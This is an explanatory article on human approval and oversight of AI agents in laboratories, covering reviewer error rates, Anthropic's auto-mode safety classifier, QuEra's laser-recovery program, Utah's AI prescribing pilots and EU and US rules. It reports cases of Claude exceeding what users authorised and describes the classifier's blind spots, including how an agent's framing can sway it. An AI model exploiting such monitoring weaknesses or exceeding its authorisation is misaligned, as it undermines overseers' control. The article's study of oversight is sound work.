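Anthropic also looked at real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Another model judged the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The planted-command experiment is stronger evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

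### Ten requests or two hundred?

Asking people for approval less often may help them pay more attention to each request, but whether they catch more errors depends on which requests they still see.

Suppose a laboratory's agent makes 200 requests a day and 1 percent of them, or two, are wrong. All figures in this example are illustrative. A reviewer who sees all 200 gets tired and catches 20 percent of the errors, or 0.4 a day. A reviewer who sees only ten requests catches 80 percent of the errors in those ten.

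If the software picks those ten at random, they will contain 0.1 errors on average. The attentive reviewer will catch 0.08 errors a day, a fifth as many as the tired one. The other 190 requests will go ahead unreviewed.

| What the reviewer sees | Errors among those requests | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 requests | 2 | 0.4 |
| Ten chosen at random | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Ten that include a quarter of the errors | 0.5 | 0.4 |
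| Ten that include 90 percent of the errors | 1.8 | 1.44 |

The two reviewers catch the same number of errors when the ten requests contain a quarter of the errors, because 20 percent divided by 80 percent is a quarter. Ten requests are only 5 percent of the total, so the selection has to be five times better than chance. That should be possible when risky steps are easy to identify, such as discarding samples or leaving the approved temperature range, but it would be much harder when the errors are in ordinary dispenses.

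Some errors do more harm than others, so a laboratory should compare reviewers by how much harm they prevent. Ten requests chosen for review are a good selection if they include one that could start a fire, even if they include none that would waste pipette tips and most of the day's errors are in the requests left out.

The 80 percent is the most doubtful number in the example. Suppose instead that the reviewer of ten requests catches 17 percent of errors and the reviewer of 200 catches 5 percent, roughly as Anthropic's testers did early and late in their sessions. The break-even point barely changes, to about 29 percent of the errors. Even if the ten requests contained both of the day's errors, the reviewer would catch only 0.34 of them on average. Asking less often therefore won't make approval a strong safeguard if people can't recognise errors.

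### Nobody there to say yes

QuEra's laser experiments had the opposite problem, because the agent paused overnight to ask questions when nobody was there to answer. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* explains that when a laser lost its frequency at night, an expert used to have to drive in and fix it. The agent often needed someone present while it developed a recovery method that the company wanted to work with nobody in the building.

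The account of the pauses comes from a case study that QuEra wrote for Anthropic. Both noze and elmerdata.ai describe it, but neither gives the number of pauses or the time lost. In another part of the project, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours. If that pace is a rough guide, an eight-hour wait would mean about 180 fewer experiments.

Waiting protected the equipment, and Claude was right not to treat silence as consent. But Claude was deciding for itself which actions were risky enough to ask about, so nobody had prepared answers for it to use overnight. Before going home, an engineer could have asked Claude which actions it expected to ask about, then approved some and forbidden the rest.

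An agent can also keep working while it waits for approval. QuEra's system used separate instances of Claude to propose a change, write it into a script, run the script and read the log. While one run waited for approval, the system could have prepared the next few for the engineer to review as a batch.

Claude Code's auto mode avoids most waiting by sending a refusal back to the agent, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It asks a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no one is available at that point, the program shuts down. A laboratory could do the same only after making its samples and equipment safe.

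### Giving the reviewer something to judge

elmerdata.ai argues that, besides paying attention, a person needs the relevant evidence, enough time, an understanding of the alternatives and the ability to refuse in order to review a request properly. For example, a student whose supervisor complains about every idle hour may not feel free to press "Deny".

QuEra's laser shows why the evidence an approver sees matters. After a disturbance, the laser can settle at the wrong frequency and still look stable. An engineer who saw only a steady signal would probably approve the next experiment. To catch the error, they would need a reading from a separate wavelength reference on the same screen.

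Adding the agent's explanation could make review worse. Anthropic found that its classifier caught fewer harmful actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the results from its tools. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence over the decision. The classifier therefore receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions.

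More context did help the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions to see which ones the classifier would miss. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether code was about to go to a public or private location, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. These results are about a model, and people may respond differently. Still, automation bias is a good reason to show a chemist the camera image and the sample's history before the agent's argument for going ahead.

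Bainbridge also argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if these aren't the most efficient. For a laboratory agent, that might mean changing one condition at a time instead of five.

Approving plans gives people a chance to think about the work as a whole, and the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people use that chance. But Anthropic put dangerous commands only in individual requests in its experiment, so there is no detection rate for plans to compare with the 13.6 percent for individual requests. Plan approval also can't replace later checks, because even an excellent plan for Genentech's protein measurement would not have stopped the liquid from foaming.

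### Testing the reviewers

A laboratory could measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as Anthropic did. The software would occasionally show a false request, such as one to discard a plate that must be kept. It would record the reviewer's answer and never send the command. If it did this once a day for 50 working days and the reviewer caught ten of the errors, the estimated detection rate would be 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would be about 11 to 33 percent, which is narrow enough to show that the reviewer isn't catching 80 percent.

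Planted errors might also keep people alert, since Mackworth's observers struggled partly because so little happened. Bainbridge warned against making a computer seem to fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A laboratory could reduce that risk by telling reviewers in advance that some errors are planted and revealing each one as soon as they answer. But reviewers might then learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones. Anthropic planted only one command per session, so its experiment can't show whether planting errors regularly improves attention.

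The test requests would also have to resemble the laboratory's real errors, because a reviewer who always refuses to discard a labelled patient sample may still approve a retry in a foaming well.

### Letting a second model screen the requests

A screening model has the best measured results of any of these remedies. In the planted-command experiment, auto mode alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. Also refusing every command the tester objected to would have stopped only six more, so having a person repeat the classifier's work on every request would have added very little.

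The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

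These are mistakes about what was authorized, and the person who gave the instruction could often settle them in seconds. A good use of human approval would be to send that person the requests that look dangerous and were only vaguely authorized.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then clears most of the false alarms. In tests, the filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the real mistakes and flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage raised the misses to 17 percent and cut the false alarms to 0.4 percent.

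Suppose a laboratory's screening model performed equally well on the 200 requests in the earlier example. The fast filter would send a person about 19 requests a day, including an average of 1.87 of the two errors. A reviewer who caught 80 percent of those would stop about 1.5 errors a day, almost four times as many as the tired reviewer who checked all 200 requests.

If the reviewer caught only 17 percent, however, the laboratory would do better without one. The reviewer would stop about 0.3 errors a day, whereas the two-stage classifier could stop 1.66 by blocking everything it flagged, while wrongly blocking less than one request a day. Letting a person overrule a screening model improves safety only if that person is good at telling the model's false alarms from the agent's errors.

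A laboratory couldn't use Anthropic's design unchanged. The classifier doesn't receive the results from the agent's tools, so it would have had no evidence of the bubble error at Genentech, and a request to try the well again would have looked routine. A laboratory's classifier would need readings directly from the cameras and instruments, without the agent's interpretation. Anthropic also lets Claude edit files within a project without a classifier check, because users can review the changes and restore earlier versions, but a laboratory can't restore a sample that way.

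Even for software, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves and warns against substituting auto mode for careful human review of critical systems. The testers' results don't contradict this advice, because they show how a group performed in one setting, not how well an expert can do with time and a reason to care.

### Keeping the skill to refuse

Those experts need to stay in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody knows about, so she wanted training to cover general problem-solving as well as specific responses. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators have the fewest chances to learn from real faults.

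Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present, perhaps because they wanted the practice. A laboratory could provide similar practice openly by having the people who approve an agent's pipetting prepare some of the plates themselves. Someone who has recently seen albumin foam in a pipette tip is more likely to refuse an agent's request to stir it again.

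## How can an agent earn permission to act alone?

A laboratory whose reviewers miss most errors, or are woken at night to approve routine steps, will want to know when its agent can act without their approval. The laboratory can have the agent turn its method into a fixed program, then test the program and run it without the agent. Alternatively, it can let the agent keep making decisions and check fewer of them as the agent's record grows. QuEra, the quantum computing company, used a fixed program to get its lasers working again, and Utah is reducing review in stages for an AI that prescribes acne treatments.

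### A laser that only looks right

QuEra's computers use lasers to control atoms. According to noze, one of these lasers has to hold its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. Feedback circuits correct the small drifts that temperature, vibration and pressure cause, but a hard enough knock shifts the frequency too far for the circuits to correct.

It can therefore be stable at the wrong frequency. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) compares the frequency to a ball that can rest in any of several dips. Returning the controls to their earlier settings doesn't move the ball out of the wrong dip. To recover, someone has to turn a coarse control far enough to carry the ball over the ridge, ease off at the right moment so that it drops into the correct dip, and then check the wavelength against a separate reference. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes.

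QuEra already had a script for this that copied, step by step, what a person does at the bench. According to noze, it worked 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra (2026) announced that four specialists had spent two to three weeks on it, whereas Anthropic reported several months, as elmerdata.ai points out. The discrepancy affects how much labour Claude seems to have saved, but not how well the new program works.

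### Freezing what the agent worked out

QuEra gave Claude the same problem on a testbed, a laser system set aside for trials. Claude tested and revised the program hundreds of times overnight. The main improvement was replacing the fixed sequence of steps with a decision tree. If the frequency has barely moved, the program adjusts only one or two controls.

People set the scope, reviewed the steps and decided what would count as proof. Evgeny Ostroumov, who led the laser work, stopped Claude more than once from spending effort on something that only looked right.

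By morning the program was recovering the laser 96 percent of the time, in about six seconds. QuEra then tested it with Claude switched off. The team disturbed the laser in seven ways, such as blocking the beam or shaking it, and ran 100 trials of each without giving the program any information about the disturbance. The program brought the laser back to the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials. Easier cases took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds, and the hardest took 10 to 14 seconds.

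In the other five trials, the program correctly reported no success, which is just as important. It reports success only when the laser is stable and its wavelength matches the reference. A reported failure causes some delay, but a wrong frequency reported as a success could spoil a calculation that runs for hours or days, and nobody would know why.

The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency by itself 43 times during the weeks of the pilot, because the testbed is in a working laboratory where people walk past. It recovered automatically every time. These unplanned faults are useful evidence because, according to noze, the final test used the same disturbances as the development run, so Claude had already practised on them. But Claude may still have been revising the program when some of the unplanned faults occurred, in which case they tested earlier versions.

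Once the agent's method is frozen in a program, an engineer can read the program, watch it pass its tests and approve it once. The same readings will produce the same commands next month, even if Anthropic has replaced the model that wrote it. In *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules*, QuEra explains that it treats an agent much like a strong engineer who has just joined the team, so skill at writing code doesn't excuse the agent from the usual checks.

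A fixed program also repeats its author's mistakes every time the same readings come up. Like the handwritten script, it can't handle a fault outside its decision tree. Claude covered many more cases than four specialists had time for, but the list is still finite, and for any other fault the best the program can do is stop and report that it has failed. In August 2026 QuEra had validated the program only on the testbed and planned to move it to live machines next.

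The same approach works for less delicate jobs. Luebbert describes asking several agents to retrieve gene sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent when her team gave them a dedicated retrieval program that people had built and the agents only had to call.

noze sees a pattern in the trials of Anthropic's hardware standard, in which the agent produces something fixed and then leaves. That describes QuEra's program well. It is a looser fit for Genentech's reusable instructions about bubbles, if an agent still has to read them and recognise when they apply.

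### Tuning still needs the agent

QuEra also asked Claude to improve the quality of the lock, and the model is still involved in this work. Twelve settings control how the feedback circuits respond, and changing one affects the others. Claude tried about 12,500 combinations. Whenever a combination made the laser lose its lock, the system returned to the previous one.

With the best settings, the laser ran for about 19 hours without losing its lock. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost lock about 30 times. QuEra then measured the noise with an instrument not used in the tuning. Claude's settings performed as well as a specialist's across most of the frequency range and removed a patch of noise near 220 kilohertz that the specialist had missed.

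Accounts of the size of the improvement also differ. According to elmerdata.ai, Anthropic describes the laser as roughly ten times quieter, while QuEra reports a fivefold drop in noise. The two figures may be measurements of different things. They may even come from different runs, since QuEra also reports a tenfold improvement for a second wavelength.

The 695 recoveries are evidence about a program that no longer changes. They don't show how Claude will behave the next time it tunes a laser, when it may try new settings. QuEra plans to package the tuning as a standalone tool. Until then, an engineer who lets Claude tune a laser overnight is trusting Claude and the limits around it. An agent at QLab, a quantum laboratory at the University of Maryland, similarly wrote and ran its own calibration code on live trapped-ion experiments, inside a safety boundary and with some guidance from an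 operator.

### Loosening review in stages

A doctor's judgement is harder to turn into a fixed script, because every patient is different. Utah is instead trying to find out how much checking an AI prescriber needs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has to work with the agency that regulates the industry to do this.

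In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that it had Utah's authorisation for AI prescribing (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). Its AI evaluates a patient's acne and issues a first prescription from a short list of skin treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some patients are already receiving these treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review.

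| Patients | What a physician does | When the physician could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription | Before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | After the AI has issued it |
| All later patients | Checks a weekly sample | Afterwards, and only if it is in the sample |

The biggest change comes after patient 100, when the physician can still correct a mistake but can no longer prevent it. That is easier to accept for a cream that irritates the skin than for a drug that could harm someone with the first dose.

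An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic since January 2026, renews existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and physicians then check a random sample of about 10 percent. Counting each class separately is a good idea, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that the system will renew insulin correctly.

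In April, the state's medical licensing board nonetheless sent a letter strongly recommending suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged the next day, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The consumer group Public Citizen complained in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

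That description is fair, but whether it is a fair objection depends on what the early, fully reviewed cases can prove. Slides from the State of Utah set out one model for AI based on how physicians are licensed, with training, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement. But a hospital resident sees patients for years before working alone.

### What a clean record proves

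Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 3 percent, the chance of 100 clean trials is about 5 percent. A clean record of that length would therefore be surprising if the true failure rate were 3 percent, and more surprising if it were higher. Statisticians call 3 percent the 95 percent upper bound. For any reasonably large n, setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

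p ≈ 3/n

This is often called the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7% | QuEra's spontaneous faults |
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's first stage, if every prescription is right |
| 250 | 1.2% | One class of drug in the Doctronic pilot, if every renewal is right |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's first two stages, if every prescription is right |
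| 700 | 0.43% | QuEra's trials, counting only wrong locks reported as successes |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | A hazard of one in 100,000 |

The bound is a worst case, not an estimate. An agent that passes 100 trials may be almost perfect, but one that fails 1 percent of the time also has a 37 percent chance of passing them all.

QuEra's program sometimes failed to recover the laser, so the rule of three doesn't apply to its recovery rate. A similar calculation for five failures in 700 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.5 percent on the failure rate. The rule does apply to the more serious failure, a wrong lock reported as a success, because that never happened. But each kind of disturbance had only 100 trials, so if one kind is especially likely to cause this failure, the bound for that kind is 3 percent.

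The more harm a mistake would do, the longer the record an agent needs. In the earlier example of an agent that discards a plate and reruns the experiment, daytime review stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below 2.4 percent, and about 126 reruns without an error would be enough to show that the rate is that low. For the overheated oxidiser, daytime review remains worthwhile until the error rate is below one in 28,000. Showing that would take 84,000 heatings without an error, or about 230 years at one a day.

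### Clean according to whom?

All these figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If a reviewer catches only a fraction d of the errors, a record with no detected errors supports a weaker bound:

p ≈ 3/(n·d)

If a physician who catches half of an AI's mistakes finds none in 100 prescriptions, this shows only that the AI's error rate is probably below 6 percent. If the physician caught mistakes only as often as Anthropic's software testers refused dangerous commands, 13.6 percent of the time, that limit would be 22 percent after 100 prescriptions and 4.4 percent after 500. Reviewing an acne case is a different task, and a doctor would probably catch more than the testers did. But unless a pilot measures how well its reviewers detect errors, a lack of reported errors could mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are missing its mistakes.

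QuEra had less of this problem because an instrument checked the wavelength. Laboratories can often add a similar check by weighing a plate or running a sample with a known answer. Where they can't, they could estimate d by planting a few errors among the early cases.

Sampling also slows the collection of evidence. If physicians check 10 percent of prescriptions, the next 1,000 add only 100 checked cases to the record, and nine out of ten mistakes reach a patient without physician review. A random sample can show that the AI has become worse, but it does very little to protect patients whose prescriptions aren't checked.

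### When the bound is too optimistic

Trials on the same day, with the same equipment, tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent works well except on one night in a hundred, when the air is so dry that every plate it prepares is useless. If it prepares 700 plates on a single night, all 700 will probably be usable. But the laboratory has tested only one night, and it would need 300 nights without failures to show that bad nights are rarer than one in a hundred.

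QuEra's five misses are like this, since they all came from one condition of the test equipment. QuEra counts that in the program's favour because the decision logic wasn't at fault, but a live machine where the condition is more common could have many more misses. Similarly, none of the 12,500 combinations of settings that Claude tried while tuning made the laser jump to another frequency. These were far from independent tests, because a search mostly tries settings close to ones that have already worked, so the risk could be above the 0.024 percent limit that the rule of three would give.

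Conditions also change after testing ends. A laboratory may switch to a cheaper brand of plate or start working with thicker liquids. An acne service that becomes popular will attract patients unlike its first 500. None of these changes produces an error message, and the agent's old test record will look as good as it did before.

A new version of the model behind an agent is a more obvious break, because it may be better on average and still fail at something the old version did well. Strictly, the count goes back to zero. A doctor is still the same person after finishing a residency, but an updated AI prescriber may be more like a new recruit. QuEra's frozen program avoids this problem because updates to Claude can't alter it.

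Laboratories can still use some of what they learned from an agent's earlier version. They can give the new version the old cases and compare its choices with the ones that experts accepted, much as Liu and colleagues in Toronto replayed recorded measurements to their agent. That works well for decisions on a screen, but it can't show whether the new version will recognise foam in a well unless the recording includes the camera images.

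### Failures too rare to wait for

Ruling out a hazard of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean trials. These would take 35 days of continuous running if each test took ten seconds, which is conceivable for a laser, but 34 years if each experiment took an hour. Even then, the hazard may depend on something that never came up in testing, such as a mislabelled bottle.

Testers can shorten the wait by causing the dangerous situation on purpose, as QuEra did when it disturbed its laser 700 times. Suppose a vessel contains the wrong residue once in every 1,000 runs, and an accident happens only if the agent fails to notice. A laboratory could stage that situation 300 times with a harmless substitute, instead of waiting for it to occur that often in about 300,000 ordinary runs. If the agent noticed every time, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of such cases, which puts the risk of an accident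 below one in 100,000 runs.

The shortcut works only if people know how often the situation arises in practice, the substitute is similar enough to the real situation, and somebody has thought of the danger. Where an accident could injure someone, a laboratory would do better to rely on equipment that prevents it than on an agent's good record.

### Taking permission back

All of Nolla's stages loosen review. An AI that got worse after patient 500 would need closer checking again, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) shows why it is best to agree in advance on how to restore it. The agreement requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, which forms part of the agreement. Either Nolla or the director of the AI office can amend the proposal, but every party has to sign the change. Regulators who wanted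 a physician to approve each prescription again would therefore need the company's signature, unless the proposal or another clause already provides for a return to that review.

Before a laboratory stops requiring human approval, it can write its own rule for when to restore it. One serious error should be enough, since the bound on serious errors was the only reason to drop approval. For minor errors, the rule can set a limit on their number. If the laboratory accepts an error rate of 1 percent, for example, it could look at the latest 300 checked actions and restore approval if seven or more were wrong. An agent with a 1 percent error rate has only about a 3 percent chance of failing that test, while one whose rate has risen to 3 percent has about an 80 percent chance.

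Small samples take longer to reveal a decline. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate jumps to 5 percent, the first week's sample has about a one in three chance of containing no errors. A laboratory that has just changed its model or its materials should therefore check larger samples for a while, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The laboratory would defeat the purpose of the test if it restarted the count after every failure until the agent completed 100 trials in a row without one. An agent that is wrong 2 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of passing on the first attempt, and with enough restarts it will eventually pass. Failures should stay in the record unless someone has found and fixed their cause, in which case the laboratory is testing a new version.

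Utah's agreement lasts 12 months from the day Nolla makes the AI available to customers, and continuing it requires an extension. Laboratories could copy this time limit without any statistics. If an agent's permission to discard plates expired every year, somebody would have to review its record before renewing it.

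## What do the rules require, and who answers for an approved action?

A laboratory can't set all of its agent's permissions itself, because the law already requires approval for some kinds of work. Most of these rules were written before AI agents existed, for experiments in which a person makes a plan, gets permission and then follows the plan. An agent may change the plan at any hour.

### Approval before AI agents

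The main US rule on laboratory chemicals is *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, which dates from 1990 and comes from OSHA, the federal regulator for workplace safety. It requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan that describes how staff will work safely. The plan must specify when an operation needs advance approval from the employer or someone the employer designates (legal text on govinfo, 2018).

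The employer chooses those operations. Lab Manager gives the example of work with a potentially explosive chemical. A laboratory could write "heating an oxidiser above 60 °C" into its plan, and the rule would then apply whether a student or an agent proposed the heating.

The standard fits automated work imperfectly. It exempts uses of chemicals that couldn't expose an employee, such as test strips and ready-made kits. The owner of a sealed robotic line might claim this exemption for an overnight run, but someone still has to load the reagents, clear jams and empty the waste. The standard also requires a written plan only for chemicals that threaten health. A chemical that is dangerous only because it feeds a fire doesn't require one, although many oxidisers are also toxic or corrosive.

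Biologists have a more formal system. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined together or made from scratch. Every institution that receives NIH money for such research has to follow them, even in projects that NIH doesn't fund. Before starting, the lead researcher has to determine the experiment's category, propose safety precautions and submit a protocol to the institution's biosafety committee.

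Some experiments also need approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026) summarises the categories. Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally requires approval from both the committee and the NIH director. Work with genes for the most lethal toxins requires approval from the committee and an NIH office. The committee must approve experiments that transfer such genetic material into people before they start.

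### When the agent changes the plan

Rules like these are easy to apply to an agent when the approval sets a limit. If the hygiene plan requires approval above 60 °C, software can hold a request for 61 °C until the designated person answers. The rules are harder to apply when someone has approved a specific written protocol. If the agent swaps one solvent for another, or halves a concentration as Carnegie Mellon's agent did, it is unclear whether it is still running the approved protocol.

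A chemist who makes one small change can usually tell whether to ask about it. An agent might make 30 changes in a night, each trivial on its own, and end up with a procedure that nobody would have approved. OSHA requires employers to review the hygiene plan at least once a year, which is far too slow to catch this. A laboratory could approve a range for each condition and have the software compare every change with the original protocol rather than with the agent's latest version.

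OSHA also requires employers to train people before giving them work that involves a new exposure to chemicals. An agent that switches solvents overnight could create such an exposure for whoever empties the waste in the morning. That person needs to know about the new solvent first, even if it is the better choice.

In biology, a change that looks minor could move an experiment into another legal category, such as when an agent trying to improve a protein uses a gene from a different organism. According to UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the committee must approve the researcher's initial protocol before work starts. Researchers normally submit later changes to the committee as amendments. If the committee meets once a month, an agent that redesigns its experiment every night can't wait for approval of each change.

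The committee could approve a set of genes and host organisms in advance, much as the Toronto researcher approved a list of wells. The agent could then choose freely from that set, but a person would have to classify anything outside it before the agent could proceed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

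The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and overrule it. They also need a stop button or something similar that halts the system "in a safe state". In a laboratory, a safe stop may take some engineering, because cutting the power to a reactor could also stop its cooling.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The exception is remote identification of people from their faces or other physical traits, where two competent people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A high-risk agent could therefore comply by working on its own while a trained person watches and can stop it.

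Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency called automation bias. But awareness doesn't ensure that overseers catch errors, and Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains a challenge to define when oversight is "effective" and to test whether a system complies.

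In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave regulators more time to work this out. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers of laboratory agents may argue about whether a new underlying model counts as such a change.

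### Why many laboratories may be outside it

Running experiments isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to most laboratory agents even without special treatment for science. The Act also excludes some research systems altogether, and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment kept this exclusion. The exclusion covers only AI developed specifically for scientific research and development and used for that "sole purpose".

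The words "specifically" and "sole" narrow the exclusion considerably. Recital 25, an explanatory paragraph reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that any other AI system remains subject to the Act when researchers use it, so a general-purpose agent doesn't become exempt when a chemist buys it.

An agent that a laboratory builds for itself is harder to classify. The Toronto team wrote its software for chemistry, but the model it uses, Claude Opus 5, is a general product. It is also unclear how far the Act covers systems that never leave the organisation that made them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that it can, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Pistillo would still exclude a system built and used only for science. His main concern is AI companies that use their own models internally,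 but a university that builds an agent could face the same question.

| How an organisation in the EU uses AI | Does the research exclusion apply? | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A university builds an agent only for its own experiments | Probably | No, if the exclusion applies |
| A company buys a general-purpose agent to run experiments | No | Probably not, because this isn't a listed high-risk use |
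| The company also uses an AI system to rank job applicants | No | Usually, from December 2027 |
| A hospital laboratory uses a diagnostic device that contains AI | No | Often, from August 2028 |
| A commercial robot uses AI to avoid hitting people | No | Not directly, because machinery has its own rules |

A laboratory that Article 14 does not cover must still follow other EU law and the professional standards of its field. It can also voluntarily adopt the article's useful parts, such as a stop button that leaves the equipment safe.

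### What changes for machines in January 2027

The machinery rules will affect some laboratories sooner. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A rig that a physicist builds for one project would probably qualify for the exemption, but a standard pipetting robot that stays on the bench for ten years would not.

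Under the definitions, several machines count as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole, and anyone who makes a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer. A laboratory that builds its own robotic line by permanently linking a robot arm, a pipetting robot and a furnace could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties, including a risk assessment for the whole line.

The regulation has special rules for safety functions that rely on machine learning, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when it detects a person. If the system has "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer can't certify it alone. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists such systems among six categories that need an outside assessment. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". The term might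 cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the much more common systems that finish learning before sale.

The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and space. It must also record the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Designers must also avoid monitoring that needs long concentration, a requirement consistent with Bainbridge's work.

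The technology news site TNW argues in *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* that whoever writes a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed may have written a regulated safety component. That is possible, because the regulation covers software that performs a safety function if a company puts it on the market separately. But a file of fixed limits doesn't learn, so it would be unlikely to fall into the self-evolving category and need an outside assessment for that reason.

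Under the 2026 amendment, Article 14 of the AI Act will also no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

An agent that only chooses experiments probably doesn't perform a safety function, since under the amendment automation and performance optimisation don't count as safety functions. But the AI Act's definition of a safety component also includes anything whose failure would endanger people or property. An agent that can overheat a furnace might meet that definition, though if the furnace has an independent temperature cut-out, it is easier to argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody.

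### Approval as a barrier to dangerous biology

All these rules assume that the person who approves an action wants it to be safe. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus would approve every step. Approval by an agent's own user therefore protects against the agent's mistakes but not against a malicious user.

This helps explain why two Stanford researchers describe the danger so differently. Le Cong, who thinks a rogue AI would need a human accomplice to release a virus, told GEN that manufacturing rules, inspections and quality checks put several more people in the way, though he acknowledged that AI is gaining access to laboratories. Drew Endy, who studies bioengineering, worries about people with questionable goals and little scientific training. He told Riddle that biology has been protected partly because it is hard to do.

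Cong and Endy could both be right, because they are imagining different cases. Cong's is an AI that needs a person's help, while in Endy's a person needs the AI, so the accomplice is there from the start. The people in Cong's other layers would still help if they handle the work. Somebody working privately might never deal with a biosafety committee, since the NIH guidelines bind institutions that receive NIH funding.

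Companies that sell synthetic DNA are well placed to check orders because they can refuse one even if the buyer has approved it. Besides screening the sequence, they can screen the customer by asking who is buying it and why. Customer screening can raise a concern even when software misses a dangerous sequence, as the software did with Wittmann and colleagues' rewritten toxins. But it may miss an employee who misuses a respected university's account, and it can delay honest researchers at small or new institutions, who have less of a record to show.

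Neither check works well if a refused customer can go to a less careful supplier. That is the best argument for legally requiring every supplier to screen, instead of leaving screening as a voluntary standard. The case for customer screening also applies to laboratories that run experiments for others. Jason Kelly of Ginkgo told Riddle that he foresees "everyday people" asking scientific questions. If they can send experiments to a robotic laboratory, its operator may be the only trained person who could refuse.

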